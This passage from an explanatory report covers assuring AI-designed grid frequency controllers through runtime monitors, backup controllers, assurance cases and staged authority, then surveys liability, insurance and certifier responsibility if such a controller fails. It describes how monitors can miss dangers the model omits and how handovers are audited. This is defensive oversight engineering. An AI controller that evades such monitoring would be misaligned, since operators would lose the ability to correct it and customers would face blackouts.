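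Waiting for more measurements reduces false alarms but uses up time. NERC's *1200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption* describes how power line faults during a Californian wildfire in 2016 distorted the near-instantaneous frequency readings in some solar inverters, which then tripped by mistake. The grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar output in the worst event. Manufacturers recommended adding a time delay, and NERC found no erroneous frequency trips after a similar event in October 2017. On the windy night, however, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds would exceed the 0.12 seconds left over.

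The operator should therefore also make false alarms harmless. Under NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard for automatic emergency schemes, the grid must normally remain stable and must not suffer a cascade if one faulty component triggers a scheme by accident. An assessor could apply the same test to the monitor by triggering it in simulation at the worst possible moment, including at every battery at once.

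Repeated switching is also dangerous, even between two stable controllers. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) prevents this by requiring a minimum time between switches. Suppose each switch can at worst double a deviation, and each controller then shrinks it by 63% every 10 seconds. The deviation is back to its original size after about 7 seconds. But this rule delays every switch, including the switch to the backup controller, which must be able to take over a grid at once.

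*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) delays only the return from the backup to the main controller. Each round trip between controllers then has two switches but only one guaranteed wait, so the wait must be about 14 seconds on the example grid. After several handovers in a day, the monitor should keep the backup in control until a person has investigated.

### The assurance case

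The operator now needs an assurance case, often called a safety case, to connect its proofs, test results and monitor in one argument. *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* quotes ONR's definition, which calls for a clear trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that nuclear operators must produce such a case under their licences and identify the conditions and limits that safety requires.

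For the example grid, the top claim could be, "With inertia of at least 102 GVA·s and frequency starting at 49.85 Hz or above, the main controller, monitor and backup together keep frequency above 49.2 Hz after any single loss of up to 1.8 GW." Five supporting claims have to be true for this to follow.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
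| The specification is right | Limits from grid rules, trials on controllers known to be bad | A harmful controller that complies, such as one that adds 5 GW | Control room and protection engineers who did not write it |
| The grid model is adequate | Comparison with recorded disturbances, hardware tests | A real event outside the predicted range, or missing relays | A modelling team with its own software and measurements |
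| The proof is valid | A certificate that a machine has checked | A gap, an extra axiom or a proof of a different statement | A verification specialist with a second proof checker |
| The installation is faithful | Matching hashes, timing tests on the real equipment | A wrong unit, setting or software version | The operator's own staff, without the supplier |
| The monitor and backup work | Proof of the switching condition, deliberate faults in tests | A late handover, empty batteries or a monitor that stops silently | A company that did not build the main controller |

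The supplier can write the proof, but the operator should keep control of the specification.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls objections to a claim defeaters and divides them into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording of 49.1 Hz after a loss of 1.5 GW. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the modelling team reused the supplier's simulator. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same approach to AI misuse, says the assessor must defeat or mitigate each defeater, or accept it as a residual doubt. The chance that two large plants fail together might be such a doubt, and the operator should name it openly when accepting it.

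If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. *Assessing confidence* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method it uses, give no threshold for how much confidence is enough, so the operator or its regulator has to choose one.

### Staged authority

The case can't be complete until the controller has run on the real grid, so the operator should extend its authority in stages. The figures below are one possible scheme for the example grid.

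| Stage | Authority | Conditions for entry | Conditions for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | Valid proof, laboratory tests passed, no unanswered defeaters | Commands that nobody can explain, or events the model fails to predict |
| Narrow band | 0.2 GW | A year of shadow running that includes two large losses | A late handover, a growing oscillation, or more than one unexplained handover a month |
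| Wider band | 0.9 GW | Another year with two large losses, and measured damping that matches the model | The same events, or any loss of the monitor's signal |

In the last two stages, the monitor should switch to the backup automatically whenever inertia falls below 102 GVA·s. The batteries should also follow the backup by default if the monitor stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal. This guards against a silent failure like the one in 2003, when FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working and its operators were unaware of problems on their grid.

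Two large losses handled successfully are weak evidence about rare failures, because they rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure probability above 78% per loss. The stages are useful mainly for finding errors in the model. In the narrow band, the controller affects frequency only slightly, and engineers can measure whether oscillations fade as fast as the model predicts before they increase the controller's authority.

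Handovers are also useful evidence. Malik treats frequent interventions as a sign that a learned controller fits its constraints poorly. NERC's standard for emergency schemes requires an analysis within 120 days of each operation or failure to operate. The owner has to establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme and whether it responded as designed, helped, or had unintended effects. A grid operator could ask the same questions about every handover.

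### When a change requires a new certificate

Under NERC's standard, an emergency scheme needs a new review if its owner changes the conditions it monitors, its actions, its level of redundancy or its logic. The standard exempts like-for-like hardware replacements and corrections of existing errors, but the exemption for corrections should not cover retraining a neural network.

A Simplex design limits how much work has to be repeated when the main controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so a new version doesn't invalidate the proof.

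| Change | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Identical replacement hardware | New installation and timing checks |
| Retrained weights or edited code in the main controller | A new stability proof, new installation checks and another period of shadow running |
| Different monitor or backup | A new certificate for the whole combination |
| Inertia, losses or delays outside the certified range | A new switching condition and a new certificate |

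A change in the grid can matter more than a change in the AI's code, because it also affects the backup. Suppose a new power station raises the largest loss from 1.8 to 2.2 GW. At 102 GVA·s and with frequency at 49.85 Hz, the backup can then make up for an error of only 0.59 GW by the main controller, down from 0.99 GW. Even with the software unchanged, the wider band of 0.9 GW would no longer be safe.

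NERC also requires a new evaluation of each emergency scheme at least every five years. That is a sensible upper limit, but a balancing certificate should expire as soon as a measured quantity leaves its range. Damare and colleagues retrain their neural network automatically while the backup is in control. Their safety proof allows this, but after retraining the operator would be running a controller that nobody had examined for stability. Retraining a copy and sending it back to shadow running would be better.

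### Objections to assurance cases and monitors

An assurance case is prone to confirmation bias because the people who write it are trying to show that the system is acceptable. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft as an example of what this bias can lead to. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges the concern and recommends searching for defeaters throughout development and considering a "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false. It also notes that outside reviewers are valuable but usually arrive late.

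The operator could pay a separate team to write the countercase and give it the same data the supplier has. *CoDefeater* investigates whether language models can help find defeaters, and a model unrelated to the one that designed the controller could cheaply supplement the team's work. These measures help little if the operator has already decided to buy the controller, so someone outside the company needs the power to refuse approval, as Ofgem did when it rejected NESO's first proposal for lower inertia.

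A more serious objection is that the monitor shares the model's omissions. Malik's check uses a simulation, so it can't reject an action whose danger the simulation leaves out. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, a monitor based on the swing equation could not have identified the rising voltage as dangerous.

A partial answer in ARIA's thesis is to check during operation whether observations are consistent with the model. If the model predicts a fall of 0.3 Hz per second after a known loss and the monitor measures 0.4, something is wrong, even if the cause is unknown. The monitor can then hand control to the backup controller. It can also measure quantities the proof doesn't cover, such as voltage.

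But a mismatch may appear only after a cascade has begun, and a backup designed on the same model may fail for the same reason. Having a different team design the backup helps less than one might expect. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which summarizes an earlier paper by Sha, reliability depends less on diversity than on a simple core that keeps the critical functions working. For the example grid, this favours a backup that relies on as few assumptions as possible, with local measurements, no communication link and a reserve that the main controller can't use.

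## Who is liable if a certified controller fails

Suppose the operator of the example grid accepts a controller, and one winter evening the controller lets frequency fall to 48.8 Hz. Load shedding disconnects 1.5 GW, and a million customers lose power for an hour. In 2013, the consultancy London Economics estimated that British customers value supply at a winter peak at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the outage costs them about £25 million, or £25 each.

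Few people would sue over £25, so the serious claims would come from people whose medical equipment stopped, from factories and from insurers. Their chances of winning depend on the country and on why the controller failed.

| Cause | Example | Who would probably have to answer for it | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance outside the certified set | Two plants trip together and remove 2.5 GW | Perhaps nobody, or the operator if it should have expected a double loss | Reasons for choosing the 1.8 GW limit |
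| Installed version differs from the verified one | An update changes the controller's gain | Whoever made or authorised the change | File hashes and change records |
| Monitor switched off | Staff disable it after repeated false alarms | The operator | Control room logs |
| Wrong specification | Without an upper limit, frequency overshoots, power stations trip and frequency then collapses | Whoever wrote or approved the specification | Review comments and drafts |
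| Certifier's error | The certifier accepts a proof that ignores a communication delay | The supplier towards victims, the certifier towards its client | The certifier's working papers |

Most of this evidence would already be in the assurance case, which could show either that the operator was careful or that it knew about a problem and did nothing.

### United States: penalties

NERC and FERC can penalise the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and NERC keeps a register of the companies that must comply with its reliability standards. Software can't be on the register, and its supplier isn't on it unless the supplier also runs part of the grid. The operator might recover a fine from the supplier under their contract, but would still be the party in breach.

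The maximum fine is about $1.6 million per violation per day. It is for breaking a standard, not for causing a blackout. A controller could allow load shedding, for instance, and still meet BAL-002's 15-minute limit for recovery.

The closest precedent for a disabled monitor is a blackout in Florida in February 2008. An engineer at Florida Power & Light turned off both the main and the backup protection while investigating a faulty switch. A short circuit then led to the loss of 22 transmission lines and 3,650 MW of customer load. The company blamed the engineer for acting without authorisation, but it paid $25 million in a 2009 settlement with FERC and NERC.

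Many North American grid operators are non-profits with no shareholders to absorb a fine. They can ask FERC for permission to recover penalties from the companies that use the grid, so customers may pay for a failure that harmed them.

### United States: claims from customers

A tariff is the set of regulator-approved terms on which a utility or grid operator provides its service. Many tariffs, including PJM's, exclude liability for interruptions unless the company was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately. Regulators accept these clauses because a utility must serve everyone at a regulated price, and unlimited liability would raise that price.

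New York's courts applied the rule after the blackout of 1977. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), a grocery chain sued for spoiled food and lost business. The state's highest court described gross negligence as a failure to exercise even slight care, and upheld a jury's finding against the utility. There was evidence that the utility's system operator had been advised to shed load and did not do so in time. Four years later, in *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, the same court rejected a claim from a tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the blackout. The contract for lighting the staircase was with his landlord, and the court did not want liability to extend to everyone in the city.

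It would be hard to argue that an operator failed to take even slight care if it had paid for an independent proof, a second model and a year of shadow running. Customers would therefore probably have no claim against the operator if the failure came from a wrong specification or a certifier's mistake. Of the five causes, knowingly running the controller with its monitor off is the most likely to defeat the tariff clause.

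In Texas, a customer may not be able to sue the grid operator, ERCOT. Although ERCOT is a private non-profit company, the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in June 2023 that it has sovereign immunity, which protects the state from most lawsuits. The court reasoned that ERCOT performs a governmental function under the state's control. One claimant, the generating company Panda Power, said misleading ERCOT forecasts had induced it to build power stations. ERCOT must still comply with NERC's standards and is still supervised by the state's utility commission.

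The local network companies that carry out ERCOT's load-shedding orders do not share this immunity, but a state tariff limits their liability. Thousands of customers sued them after the winter storm of February 2021. In 2025, the Texas Supreme Court rejected the customers' intentional nuisance claims and found their gross negligence allegations insufficient as written, but let them restate the gross negligence allegations.

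A tariff normally protects the utility, not its software supplier, so injured customers might sue the supplier instead. American product liability is mostly state law, and a claimant usually does not have to prove negligence if a product was defective. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. They have traditionally treated mass-market software more like goods and custom software more like a service, and service providers are normally liable only for negligence. A balancing controller written for one grid looks like custom work. But courts are becoming more open to product liability claims over software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app proceed.

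Even if the controller counts as a product, most states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. Someone whose ventilator failed in a blackout could sue, but a shop that only lost an hour's sales probably could not.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) classifies software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over a network. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, states that the new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

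An older controller can come under the new rules if somebody modifies it substantially, because the law then treats it as a new product from the date of the modification. Retraining a neural network could count as a substantial modification if it changed the controller's performance in a way that the original risk assessment had not foreseen and also increased the risk. The normal ten-year limit on liability would then start again.

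The directive gives rights only to natural persons, meaning people and not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss in the example blackout | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Injury to a patient whose ventilator stops at home | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Food that spoils in a household freezer | Probably, as damage to private property |
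| A laptop used for both work and home | Yes |
| A bakery's lost sales | No, because this is purely economic loss |
| Damaged equipment in a refinery | No, because its use is exclusively professional |
| A company's corrupted database | No |

The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500, which ruled out most claims for spoiled food. The new directive has no minimum. An insurer that has paid an injured person can also take over that person's claim, so thousands of small claims might reach court together.

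#### Who counts as the manufacturer

The company that sells the finished controller is its manufacturer. If the operator has a controller developed for its own use, or builds one itself with a general-purpose AI, the operator is the manufacturer, because the definition expressly includes anyone who makes a product "for their own use". The operator then takes on the liability that a supplier would otherwise have.

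The company behind the general model is harder to hold liable. The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and a supplier that builds a defective component into a product shares liability with the component's maker. But a model that wrote the controller and had no further role resembles a design tool more than a component. The directive also doesn't count "the mere source code of software" as a product, because it is information, although the running program is a product. A claimant would probably do better to sue the company that turned the code into a working controller.

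Whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. This rule matters when the installed version differs from the verified one. If the operator retrained the weights without the supplier's consent, the operator would have to show that the damage came from a part it had not changed. If the supplier sent the update, it could not avoid liability by showing that the version it originally sold was sound.

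Electricity is also a product, and the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that, under the 1985 directive, a network company is its producer if it changes the voltage before delivery to customers. The case concerned the French company Enedis and damage from excess voltage. The argument that the electricity was defective is weaker for a blackout, because the directive judges a product by its safety, not its fitness for use, and it is odd to call missing electricity unsafe. A claimant could avoid this problem by arguing instead that the controller was the defective product.

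#### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. A certificate helps the manufacturer argue that the controller was safe, but does not decide whether it was. A statement in the manual that the guarantee ends at 1.8 GW would not decide it either, because warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. A court could ask whether the public would expect protection against two plants failing in one storm. The 1.8 GW limit is more persuasive if it came from the grid's security standard than if the supplier chose it because the proof failed above that level.

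The injured person must normally prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Few people could do this for a neural network, so the directive provides some help. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, including documents that it has to create for the purpose, while protecting trade secrets. Courts must presume a defect if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered,
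- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage, or
- it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the law requires a log, a missing one can count as a breach of that requirement. A court should also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can dispute all of this, and a good way would be to rerun a fixed controller on its saved inputs.

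#### The undiscoverable defect

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The proof must cover the whole period in which the product is within its control, including any time when the manufacturer can still supply updates.

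This defence would seldom help in the five cases, because engineers already know that communication takes time, that frequency needs an upper limit and that plants can fail together. A missing delay is discoverable even if a manufacturer with a machine-checked proof sincerely believes that its controller has no defect. The defence suits a failure caused by a physical effect that no scientist had yet described. Member states may also remove it for specific types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

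The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage. If the operator switched off a monitor that kept raising false alarms, a claimant could argue that the false alarms were themselves a defect, since bored or irritated staff could foreseeably switch the monitor off. The supplier would reply that the product was safe with its monitor running. If the supplier and the operator were both liable, the claimant could recover the full amount from either, and the two would then have to divide it between themselves.

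The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and national law can't cap it. However, when a larger manufacturer uses a small software company's program, the two may agree that the software company won't have to reimburse the manufacturer for any compensation it pays.

#### What remains in national law

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, presuming that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A factory with financial losses therefore still depends on its contracts and on national negligence rules, which differ by country.

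EU countries must also pass legislation to implement the Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. The German justice ministry, for example, published a draft in September 2025 to replace Germany's Product Liability Act. If a country is late, its courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person can't rely on the directive alone against a private company. An operator that buys a controller for use in several countries has to check each country's statute, including whether it keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects.

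### Great Britain: payments without compensation

The British blackout of August 2019 was close in size to the example. After Ofgem investigated, three companies agreed to pay a total of £10.5 million. The owners of the Hornsea wind farm and the Little Barford power station paid £4.5 million each because their plants had failed to stay connected. UK Power Networks paid £1.5 million because it had started to reconnect customers on two of its networks before the operator told it to. Ofgem did not find that National Grid ESO had broken its licence.

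The sum equals about £9.50 for each of the 1.1 million disconnected customers, but it went to a fund for energy-related good causes instead. British rules normally entitle customers to a fixed payment if their network company takes more than 12 hours to restore supply. In 2019 everyone had power again within about 45 minutes, so they did not qualify. Some of the worst disruption was to trains, which stopped because of their own protection settings.

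A business suing for negligence usually cannot recover profits it lost without suffering physical damage. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the cable supplying a steelworks, which lost power for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal awarded the steelworks £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit on it. It refused £1,767 for the profit on four more melts the steelworks could have completed during the outage, because that loss did not result from physical damage. The same rule would exclude most business losses in the example.

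Contracts restrict claims further. The code that governs connection to the British transmission system limits liability between its members to physical damage, up to £5 million per incident, and excludes lost profit. Ofgem can fine a licensed company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its licence or another legal duty, which is a far greater threat to a network company than individual lawsuits. This penalty also does not apply to a supplier without a licence.

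Great Britain has not adopted the EU's new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault for defective products and expressly includes electricity, but it does not mention software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of this gap.

### Spain: the bill for 28 April 2025

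The Iberian blackout shows how long it can take to divide the cost when many companies contributed. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, announced its first batch of penalty proceedings on 17 April 2026, almost a year after the blackout. A week later, CNMC (2026) explained that it had found signs of breaches over long periods, some of them on days other than the day of the blackout. It stressed that the proceedings do not by themselves mean the companies caused the blackout, which had many causes. The proceedings can last 9 to 18 months, depending on the seriousness of the alleged breach, so the longest of the first batch may run until October 2027.

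The regulator, the CNMC, has since opened about a hundred cases. Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout* puts the highest possible fine at €60 million or a share of annual turnover. The first proposed fines look much milder. According to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026), published on 3 December, they are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC could downgrade some serious cases to minor ones. The CNMC alleges very serious breaches in only three cases, against the utility Iberdrola, a company called ANAT, and Redeia, the parent of the grid operator Red Eléctrica.

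In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator, the CNMC, expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. According to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026), the CNMC has already cut the operator's incentive payment for running the system in 2025 by 84%, because of errors in its forecasts and a sharp rise in the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid. The payment depends on results, so the CNMC could cut it without first deciding who caused the blackout.

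The largest known lawsuit comes from the oil company Repsol, which is claiming €120 million. Its refineries had to switch to an emergency mode, which damaged equipment and greatly reduced output (Irigoyen, 2026, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*). Repsol sued after an attempt to settle failed, and named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable. Irigoyen describes Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa as the companies that had contracts to supply the refineries, while Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) says the claim is against their distribution businesses and concerns five industrial sites. The difference matters legally because a supplier that promised electricity may owe compensation under its contract even if another company caused the interruption.

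Repsol has a precedent of sorts in an earlier case won by its Basque subsidiary, Petronor, in which the court ordered Iberdrola to pay €17.88 million. But lawyers told García-Juez (2026), in *Repsol emprende una arriesgada maniobra y exige 120 millones por el apagón*, that Repsol's new case is quite different and much more complex. Many insurers filed claims, a number of them against Red Eléctrica, before the first anniversary of the blackout to keep their rights from expiring. Industry sources quoted by Irigoyen expect the litigation to take more than two years.

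Each household has far less at stake. In September 2026, a court accepted the consumer organisation OCU's request for conciliation, a formal attempt to settle, with Red Eléctrica and the utilities. Economía Digital's *La Justicia admite la conciliación de la OCU contra Red Eléctrica* (2026) puts the average outage at 12 hours and the compensation for an urban home without power for that long at about €17. Repsol's claim equals the compensation for seven million such homes.

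Any claim based on fault will depend on what the operator knew. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* quotes recordings from 7 April 2025, in which a distribution control centre in Seville warned Red Eléctrica of a severe voltage problem and was told that the same was happening all over Spain. The recordings suggest that staff knew of problems with voltage control. However, a defendant would certainly point out that the Seville centre was complaining of very low voltage, whereas the grid collapsed three weeks later because voltage was too high.

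For the example grid, the equivalent evidence would be an unanswered objection in the assurance case, or a log of handovers that nobody investigated. An operator that keeps such records risks being found at fault, but in Europe withholding them from a court can lead it to presume that the product was defective.

### Can victims sue the certifier?

The EU directive lists manufacturers, importers and distributors among the liable parties, but not certifiers. A claim against a certifier has to rely on national law and usually requires proof of negligence.

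The best-known European cases concern TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that certified the quality system of the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hidden this from the inspectors. PIP went bankrupt after the fraud was discovered in 2010, so women who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records. But if it had evidence that the product might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. National law determined whether patients could claim damages if the certifier failed in its duties. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed one woman's claim that year, but accepted in a separate case in 2020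 that a certifier can be liable to patients if it breaches its duties. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

These judgments rest on European medical device law, which gave the certifier a formal role in protecting patients. A private certifier of a balancing controller has no such role, and for electricity the EU AI Act lets the provider assess its own compliance. A claimant would have to persuade a court that the certifier nevertheless took on responsibility for people it had never dealt with.

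British courts have been reluctant to accept this for property. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor from a ship classification society allowed a cracked vessel to sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with about $6 million of cargo. The House of Lords refused the cargo owners' claim against the society, partly because allowing it would have upset how shipping law already divided the risk. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), by contrast, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash. On these precedents, the patient with the ventilator would have a better claim than the factory, though still an uncertain one.

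If the operator hired the certifier, it is in a stronger position than the public because it can sue for breach of contract. The outcome depends on what the certifier agreed to check. The certifier is not responsible for a delay that the model omitted if it only agreed to confirm that a proof was valid for that model, but it probably is if it agreed to confirm that the model was adequate for the grid. A certificate should therefore name the file, the specification and the model it covers, and state which claims in the assurance case the certifier examined.

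### Contracts and AI developers' disclaimers

The operator and its supplier can agree how to divide losses between themselves, even where they cannot limit a victim's rights. Suppliers often want to cap their liability at the price of the software, while the operator wants a cap that reflects the damage. Operators could reasonably ask for a much higher cap, or no cap, if the supplier installs an unverified version, because the supplier controls what it installs. The supplier could ask for protection if the operator disables the monitor or runs the controller when grid inertia is below the certified minimum.

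The supplier usually can't pass much of its liability on to the developer of the AI model it used. Business terms for general-purpose models commonly provide the service "as is" and limit damages to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the supplier paid £300,000 in that period and had to compensate a £25 million loss, it could recover at most 1.2% of it. The developer has a reasonable argument for these terms, because it can't inspect every program its customers build and earns the same from a battery controller as from a website. But they leave the supplier to find the model's design errors or bear most of the loss they cause, even though the developer is the one with direct control over the model.

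Courts do not enforce every liability cap. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an English local council had lost more than £1 million because of an error in software for calculating a local tax. The supplier, ICL, had a contract that limited its liability to £100,000. The courts found the limit unreasonable, noting that ICL had much greater resources and was insured for £50 million, while the council had little bargaining power. A national grid operator has more bargaining power than the council did, so it cannot count on a court to set aside a cap it has agreed to.

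### Insurance

Insurance can make a supplier's promise credible, because a small company could not pay £25 million by itself. The insurer needs to estimate how often the controller will fail. If it assumes the rate Britain tolerates, one fall to 48.8 Hz in 270 years, the expected cost is about £93,000 a year. If the true rate is one in 20 years, the expected cost is £1.25 million a year. A few years without a failure would not show which rate is right, so the insurer would have to price the policy mainly on the certification evidence. It could send its own engineers to examine that evidence.

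Insurers are also cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI to its general liability wording in January 2026. Whether such an exclusion applies to a fixed controller that an AI once helped to write depends on the wording, and an operator should settle this before a failure. The bigger difficulty is that losses may arrive together. Insurance works well when policyholders' losses are independent, but the same faulty droop software at hundreds of battery sites would produce hundreds of claims at once.

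Customers can buy their own insurance, but business interruption policies often exclude the first hours of a power cut. A one-hour outage would usually fall within that waiting period.

### Should certification protect the operator?

The case for a liability shield is that, without one, the operator may keep an older, less reliable controller because nobody will blame it for doing so. If a new controller saves money, most of the benefit reaches customers through lower bills, while the operator faces the inquiry if the controller fails. A guarantee that certification protects the operator from lawsuits would encourage it to adopt the better controller and pay for a thorough assessment. The guarantee would also prevent a court from deciding in hindsight that a disturbance set accepted by independent experts was obviously too small.

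In the United States, the SAFETY Act of 2002 lets a company that sells anti-terrorism technology apply to the Department of Homeland Security for approval. Approval can limit the company's liability for a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department requires, and a further certification gives it a strong defence against product claims. Congress feared that companies would otherwise keep useful technology off the market. The first draft of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given AI developers a similar defence if an approved private body had certified their models.

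The opposing argument is that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a better monitor costs £200,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of the £25 million blackout from 2% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by £250,000 a year, so an operator that paid for the damage would buy it. An operator with a shield would save £200,000 a year by not buying it. That operator would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier and to keep using an old certificate as the grid changed.

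Courts have long resisted treating approval or common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Lawsuits also make companies disclose documents they would not publish voluntarily, which other operators can learn from.

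The same problem can arise under the present rules. If tariff clauses and the bar on economic loss leave the operator to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the better monitor saves it £25,000 a year, too little to justify buying one even without a new shield. In most of the places described here, operators already have much of the protection that supporters of a shield want. Their remaining incentive to be careful comes largely from regulators, through fines, performance payments and the power to refuse approval.

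A narrow liability shield is easier to defend than a general one. It could protect the operator when an independent certifier makes a mistake that the operator had no reason to suspect, or when a disturbance exceeds a limit that the regulator approved. It should not apply if the operator installed a different version, switched off the monitor, or kept running the controller after conditions left the certified range. The operator would have to produce its records to qualify, which would give it a reason to keep them.

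Somebody would still have to compensate the injured. The EU directive allows member states to set up funds for victims who can't otherwise get compensation, and customers could pay for one through their electricity bills. If 1.5 GW supplies a million customers, the example grid has about 20 million. If one such blackout happened every 20 years, covering the full £25 million would cost each customer about 6 pence a year, although serious injuries would add to that.
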